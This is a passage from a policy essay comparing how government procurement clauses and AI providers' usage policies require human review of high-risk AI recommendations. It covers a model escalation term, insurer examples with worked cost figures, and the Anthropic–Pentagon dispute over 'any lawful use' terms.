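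The clause's coverage also depends on the type of technology rather than the stakes of the decision. It covers language models, chatbots, agents and similar products that the government buys and that handle its data. The same terms apply to a chatbot that drafts newsletters and one that recommends loan refusals. The clause covers a face-recognition system or a statistical model that scores loan applicants only if a language model is a material feature of it. The March draft covered AI systems generally, but GSA narrowed the clause, and it now leaves out many high-impact uses. The narrower scope may be reasonable for a clause about protecting data, but an agency can't treat the clause as a substitute for terms on review.

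### The European model clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in March 2025, come closer to regulating review. They are voluntary for public buyers and come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The high-risk version largely turns the AI Act's requirements into contractual duties. The supplier must build a system that people can oversee effectively and that records events automatically, and must correct it if it doesn't meet the requirements. The supplier must also cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions.

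A European city can therefore require oversight features in a contract it signs now, although the matching duties in the AI Act don't start until December 2027. But the clauses, like GSA's, only require the supplier to make review possible. The city still decides which cases a person reviews and how much time the reviewer has.

### Writing an escalation term

An enforceable term has to say when a case goes to a person and what happens until she decides. For the loan system, the agency could write something like this:

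1. **Trigger.** The system sends a case to a reviewer whenever it recommends refusing a loan or offering worse terms, and whenever an applicant asks. It also sends a random 2% of the cases it would approve.
2. **Hold on action.** Until the reviewer records a decision, the system can't send a letter, change the applicant's file or pass its recommendation to another office.
3. **Reviewer's qualification.** Only staff whom the agency has trained and tested on the loan rules and the system's known errors may have a reviewer's account.
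4. **Access to the record.** The reviewer can open the full application and every document the system used, and can ask the applicant for more.
5. **Log.** The system records its recommendation, the version of the model, the documents the reviewer opened, the time she spent, her decision and her reasons.
6. **Audit right.** The agency and its inspector general may copy the log and put test cases through the system without warning.
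7. **Remedy.** If a refusal goes out without review, the supplier must identify every affected applicant within five working days. The agency must reopen those cases, and the supplier pays for the work if its software caused the failure.

The parts depend on each other. Without a hold, the reviewer may start reading after the family has received its refusal. An auditor needs a log to tell a careful review from a quick click. If the log showed that one officer confirmed 200 refusals in an afternoon without opening any payslips, the agency would have strong evidence that the review wasn't working.

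| Part of the term | GSA's clause | EU model clauses for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | None for individual cases |
| Hold on action | None for individual cases | People must be able to override the output or stop the system |
| Reviewer's qualification | None | Left to the buyer |
| Access to the record | Links to sources and a summary of steps, in the March draft | Output that people can interpret, with instructions for use |
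| Log | Auditable record of the model's steps, in the June draft | Automatic record of the system's events |
| Audit right | Automated tests by the government | Audits by or for the buyer |
| Remedy | Suspension of the model, and limited costs after termination | Correction by the supplier |

Both contracts are strongest on the parts that suppliers can build or hand over. Neither specifies what triggers review or what qualifications the reviewer needs, because those depend on the use. A standard clause for every agency couldn't sensibly require a loan officer for loan refusals and a radiologist for scan results. It could require each agency to fill in those details before using a system for high-impact decisions, in blanks that the contracting officer can't leave empty.

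The remedies also protect the government better than the applicants. Under the final GSA clause, a supplier's liability for the cost of shutting down a system after termination for cause can't exceed 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the limit is $1 million, and none of that money is for families who lost a house. Suspending a system prevents further harm, but because it also halts useful work, an agency with a backlog may hesitate to do it. A duty to find and reopen the affected cases would help applicants more.

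An escalation term is also weak because its only parties, the agency and the supplier, may both want to drop it. If reviews create a backlog, the agency might ask the supplier to switch off the hold, and the supplier has little reason to refuse a customer. The applicants would have no say and might never find out. The agency could guard against this by making any change to the hold invalid until its chief AI officer signs a waiver and sends a copy to the inspector general. OMB's rules would then require the agency to justify the change publicly, as with any other waiver.

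## How AI providers require review through their usage policies

An AI supplier's usage policy imposes conditions on the customer, which may be a private insurer or landlord that no agency rule covers. This differs from procurement, in which an agency buying an AI system can impose conditions on the supplier.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for example, make the company's usage policy part of the customer's contract. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that the policy also applies to companies that get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and anyone who runs an AI agent is responsible for what the agent does. If a software firm builds a claims program on Claude and sells it to an insurer, both have to follow the policy.

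The main penalty for a violation is loss of access. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could throttle, suspend or terminate a customer's access if it learned of a violation. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that since 12 November 2026 Anthropic only has to "suspect" a violation, and that it can also give a warning or limit the customer's use. The lower threshold suits a rule on human review, because Anthropic will rarely have proof that a customer broke the rule.

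### What a provider can see

Suppose a health insurer sends Claude treatment requests with the patients' medical notes, and Claude recommends approving or denying each request. Anthropic can monitor these inputs and outputs, so it could discover that the insurer uses Claude for coverage decisions. But it can't see whether a nurse then opened the notes, how long she spent on them, or whether her manager lets her disagree with the recommendation.

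There may be clues about whether anyone reviewed the case. If the insurer's software requests a denial letter from Claude two seconds after the recommendation, probably nobody reviewed the case in between. But the letter might still wait in a queue for the nurse's approval, and there is no such clue if the insurer writes its letters with other software.

OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, so it learned about some uses earlier. It dropped this requirement in November 2022 and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead, according to the change log in its *Usage policies* (2023). Monitoring works better with many customers, but registration lets a provider ask who will review the output before anyone acts on it.

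### Eleven areas and a qualified person

Anthropic requires review of any "High-risk AI Recommendation", which means a recommendation in one of eleven areas. The first three mostly concern advice to individuals, and the other eight mostly concern decisions about them.

| Area | Examples of recommendations that need review |
|---|---|
| Legal | What to do in a specific dispute, documents to sign or file |
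| Medical | Diagnosis, treatment, dose |
| Finance | Which investments to buy or sell, what to claim on a tax return |
| Credit | Approving, refusing or reducing a loan |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy, deciding a claim, medical necessity |
| Housing | Ranking applicants, eviction, foreclosure |
| Employment | Screening, hiring, shifts, pay, dismissal |
| Education and credentials | Admissions, professional licences, findings of misconduct |
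| Healthcare access | Triage, waiting lists, ending a treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility, amount, suspension |
| Legal status and adjudication | Asylum, immigration status, civil cases |

The list includes a private landlord's system for choosing whom to evict, which the EU's list leaves out. The policy also avoids the circularity of OMB's principal-basis test, because a recommendation to deny a claim stays high-risk no matter how carefully someone reviews it.

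A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or carries out the decision. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the recommendation, a licence if the law requires one for the activity, and the authority to change it. The policy doesn't specify whether the reviewer must see the underlying record or how much time the review needs, so both depend on how "meaningfully" is interpreted. Cigna's doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, would fail under any sensible interpretation, but a nurse who spent two minutes might pass even if the notes took 20 minutes to read.

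The policy also makes the reviewer responsible for the accuracy of the result, whereas earlier versions made the customer's business responsible. The customer still has to comply with its contract, but the new wording fits Elish's account of a "moral crumple zone" uncomfortably well. An insurer that sets the two-minute limit could blame the nurse for a wrong denial.

Customers must also tell people that they used AI to produce the advice or decision, though they don't have to name Claude. A patient who knows her insurer used AI may be more likely to appeal. But the insurer doesn't have to tell her who reviewed her case or how to challenge the result, unless the law requires it.

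The policy exempts from review work that supports a high-risk recommendation without providing one. Examples include general information, explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already made, and rules that the model applies without judgement. Most of this is sensible. An explanation of how small claims courts work, for example, doesn't need a lawyer's review. The weak point is the exemption for internal summaries and analysis. Nobody has to check a summary against the patient's notes, so if Claude leaves out a failed course of physiotherapy, an employee may deny her an operation because she seems not to have tried a cheaper treatment. An insurer could also have Claude analyse the file and another company's model recommend the denial, then argue that Claude never made a recommendation.

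### Police and courts

Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to "make or suggest decisions" in law enforcement or criminal justice, including whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release early. The ban applies even when a qualified person reviews the output, but police and courts may still use Claude for legal research. OMB presumes most of the prohibited uses to be high-impact but lets agencies proceed with safeguards.

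The boundary is awkward in immigration. Officials may use Claude to recommend whether to grant asylum, with review, because immigration status is one of the eleven areas, but they may not use it to recommend whether to arrest the same applicant. A ban also gives up any improvement a good system could bring, and the bail research by Angelova and colleagues suggests that some judges could make much better decisions. In the ban's favor, reviewers have a poor record of catching errors, and wrongful jail time can't be undone.

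### From advice to decisions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) required review only for businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. It banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced a new category of high-risk uses, and the policy that took effect that June required a qualified professional to review advice or decisions about individuals in seven areas. Credit, jobs and housing moved from the prohibited list to this category. The change was modest because the ban on automated decisions already left room for a person to decide. The new rule added that the person had to be qualified.

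Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) then narrowed the requirements to cases where a model's outputs were "consumer-facing", which excluded dealings between businesses. If only an insurer's staff saw Claude's recommendations, the insurer could argue that it had no duty to review them, even though a patient might lose her treatment.

| In force from | Uses that needed review | An insurer's internal tool recommends a denial |
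|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Legal, medical or financial advice to consumers | Not covered, unless the denial counted as advice |
| June 2024 | Advice and decisions about individuals in seven areas | Covered |
| September 2025 | High-risk uses with consumer-facing outputs | Arguably not covered |
| November 2026 | Recommendations in eleven areas | Covered |

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications. Customers still have the same two duties, review and disclosure. But the new text clearly covers decisions in which the person affected never sees the model's output, whereas the 2025 announcement left it unclear whether such decisions were covered. Anthropic also removed automated journalism from the high-risk list.

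### One insurer and five policies

Other providers' rules are much shorter. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025) prohibit the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include insurance, medicine and law enforcement, so a police force could apparently use OpenAI's models, with human review, for a recommendation that it couldn't get from Claude. OpenAI also bans tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. For its agent, OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* calls only for "human involvement" in sensitive decisions.

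Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" made "without human supervision" in high-risk areas, including insurance. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its enterprise AI services required "appropriate human oversight" of decisions with a consequential impact on someone's legal or financial position.

Google also offers medical models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits automated decisions in healthcare and insurance and mentions no exception for human supervision. But the ban appears under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so an insurer might argue that it doesn't apply to an honest decision. Enforcement is a larger problem, because Google can't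 monitor or switch off a model that runs on the insurer's own computers.

Suppose the health insurer receives 10,000 requests a month for advance approval of treatment that a doctor has ordered. Its tool recommends approving 8,500 in full, approving 500 in part (for example, 10 physiotherapy sessions instead of 20) and denying 1,000. The policies would probably apply as follows.

| Policy | Automatic full approval | Automatic partial approval | Denial that an employee signs without reading |
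|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| OpenAI | Prohibited, if the decision is high-stakes | Prohibited, if the decision is high-stakes | Depends on what counts as "review" |
| Google | Allowed | Prohibited, if the cut is a material detriment | Arguably allowed, if someone supervises the process |
| Microsoft | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Depends on what is "appropriate" | Probably prohibited |
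| Google, open medical models | Prohibited, read literally | Prohibited, read literally | Unclear |

Anthropic's policy is the only one of the five that is fairly definite in every column. The others leave more to the customer's interpretation, and a customer who wants to save money will probably choose the one that costs least to follow. Insurers can also choose their supplier, so the only effect of a strict policy may be that the least careful insurers switch to a different model.

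### When the answer is yes

Anthropic lets customers act on four kinds of AI recommendation without prior human review: to pay an insurance claim, to approve care that a clinician has ordered, to grant eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, and to grant or continue a public benefit. The law must permit it, and the result must be "wholly favorable to the individual", which excludes partial approvals, reduced amounts and approvals with conditions. The exemption removes only the duty to review, so an insurer, for example, should still tell patients that it used AI.

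The best argument for the exemption is that reviewers have limited time. Reviewing all 10,000 requests for 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours a month. If the insurer pays for only 500 hours, reviewers can spend three minutes on every request, or they can skip the full approvals and spend 20 minutes on each denial and partial approval, which is much better for patients.

Wrong approvals still do harm. Suppose that 2% of the full approvals in this example are wrong and that each wastes $600, for a total of $102,000 a month. Reviewing all 8,500 at $60 an hour would cost $170,000 and, if reviewers caught 60% of the errors, save about $61,000, so these savings don't justify prior review. The insurer also has a strong reason to look for such errors itself because it pays for them, although policyholders may eventually pay too through higher premiums.

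The calculation changes if a wrong approval can injure the patient. A doctor might order a needless back operation, and the insurer's tool might approve it. If 400 approvals each month are for surgery or dangerous drugs, reviewing only those would cost $8,000 a month, or $96,000 a year. If a needless operation does $100,000 of harm, preventing one a year would cover the cost. Anthropic's condition that a clinician ordered the care gives some protection, but the clinician may be wrong or may profit from the operation. The exemption would be safer if it excluded treatment that can cause serious and lasting harm.

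Public benefits differ because a mistaken approval can harm the recipient if the agency later asks for the money back. If a system wrongly grants a woman $400 a month and the agency notices after ten months, she may owe $4,000 that she has already spent on rent. An agency that approves benefits automatically should check a random sample of approvals every month, and should not make recipients repay money they received because of its system's mistake.

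A favourable decision can also harm someone else, for example by taking one of a clinic's 100 treatment places from another patient. Anthropic requires review of waiting-list priority but not of a finding that someone is eligible, although the two can have the same effect when the number of places is fixed. The company sensibly left hiring, housing and credit out of the exemption, because choosing one applicant usually means rejecting others, and a borrower can lose her home over a loan she should never have received.

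### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

A large enough customer can refuse a provider's conditions. Anthropic's policy allows the company to agree on different limits with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. According to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

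In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. The government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed from the department's systems within 180 days.

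On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked the measures Anthropic had challenged there but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree.

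The government's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove elected leaders, Congress can change the law and courts can enforce it, but the public has no such control over a company's executives. On this view, a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful use. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the government's central point is the practical one that the Pentagon shouldn't have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

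The case for the supplier is that a lawful use can still be unsafe. The law may also lag behind the technology. American agencies can already lawfully buy a good deal of personal data, and a model that could process all of it might make mass surveillance practical before Congress had voted on it. Anthropic argued in court that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

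The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to penalise a company for refusing, because elected officials can set military policy without being entitled to every supplier's help. Judge Lin drew roughly this distinction. The distinction would be harder to maintain if only one company had an adequate model, since its refusal would then determine what the military could do. But several companies now sell very capable models.

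Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare comes close to requiring that a person decide before a weapon kills. Anthropic kept the ban and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the ban no longer restrains the Pentagon. Other suppliers may have similar limits. OpenAI's principles for national security work rule out "mass domestic surveillance", as well as decisions about the use of force without "appropriate human judgment and accountability". The word "appropriate" gives the military more room than a ban would, and OpenAI and the military may disagree about what it means.

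### Evidence of enforcement

Published evidence of enforcement mostly concerns misuse that is visible in the text. Anthropic has reported that state media outlets and commercial firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.002% of them contained requests that broke the company's election rules.

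The same method couldn't measure how often customers skip human review, because a conversation looks the same whether or not anyone checks the answer afterwards. The election figures also come from the company's consumer app, whereas an insurer would normally connect its own software to the model. A count of customers Anthropic had warned or suspended for skipping review would be more useful, but its policy doesn't commit it to publishing one. The policy also doesn't require customers to log their reviews or test whether their reviewers catch errors. Outsiders therefore have no good way to tell whether most customers comply.

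Customers who want looser safeguards for cybersecurity or life sciences work can apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic decides whether they are eligible. Anthropic could similarly ask any customer with more than, say, 1,000 high-risk recommendations a month to describe its review process and submit the results of a test with planted errors. The insurer could exaggerate, but a false statement would give Anthropic a much clearer reason to act than a suspicion based on the timing of letters.

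Such checks would cost the provider money and might drive customers to a rival that asks for less. Suspending the insurer would also delay approval for the 8,500 patients whose requests the tool would have approved. A provider could instead let the insurer use the tool only for full approvals until the insurer showed that a qualified person was reading the denials.
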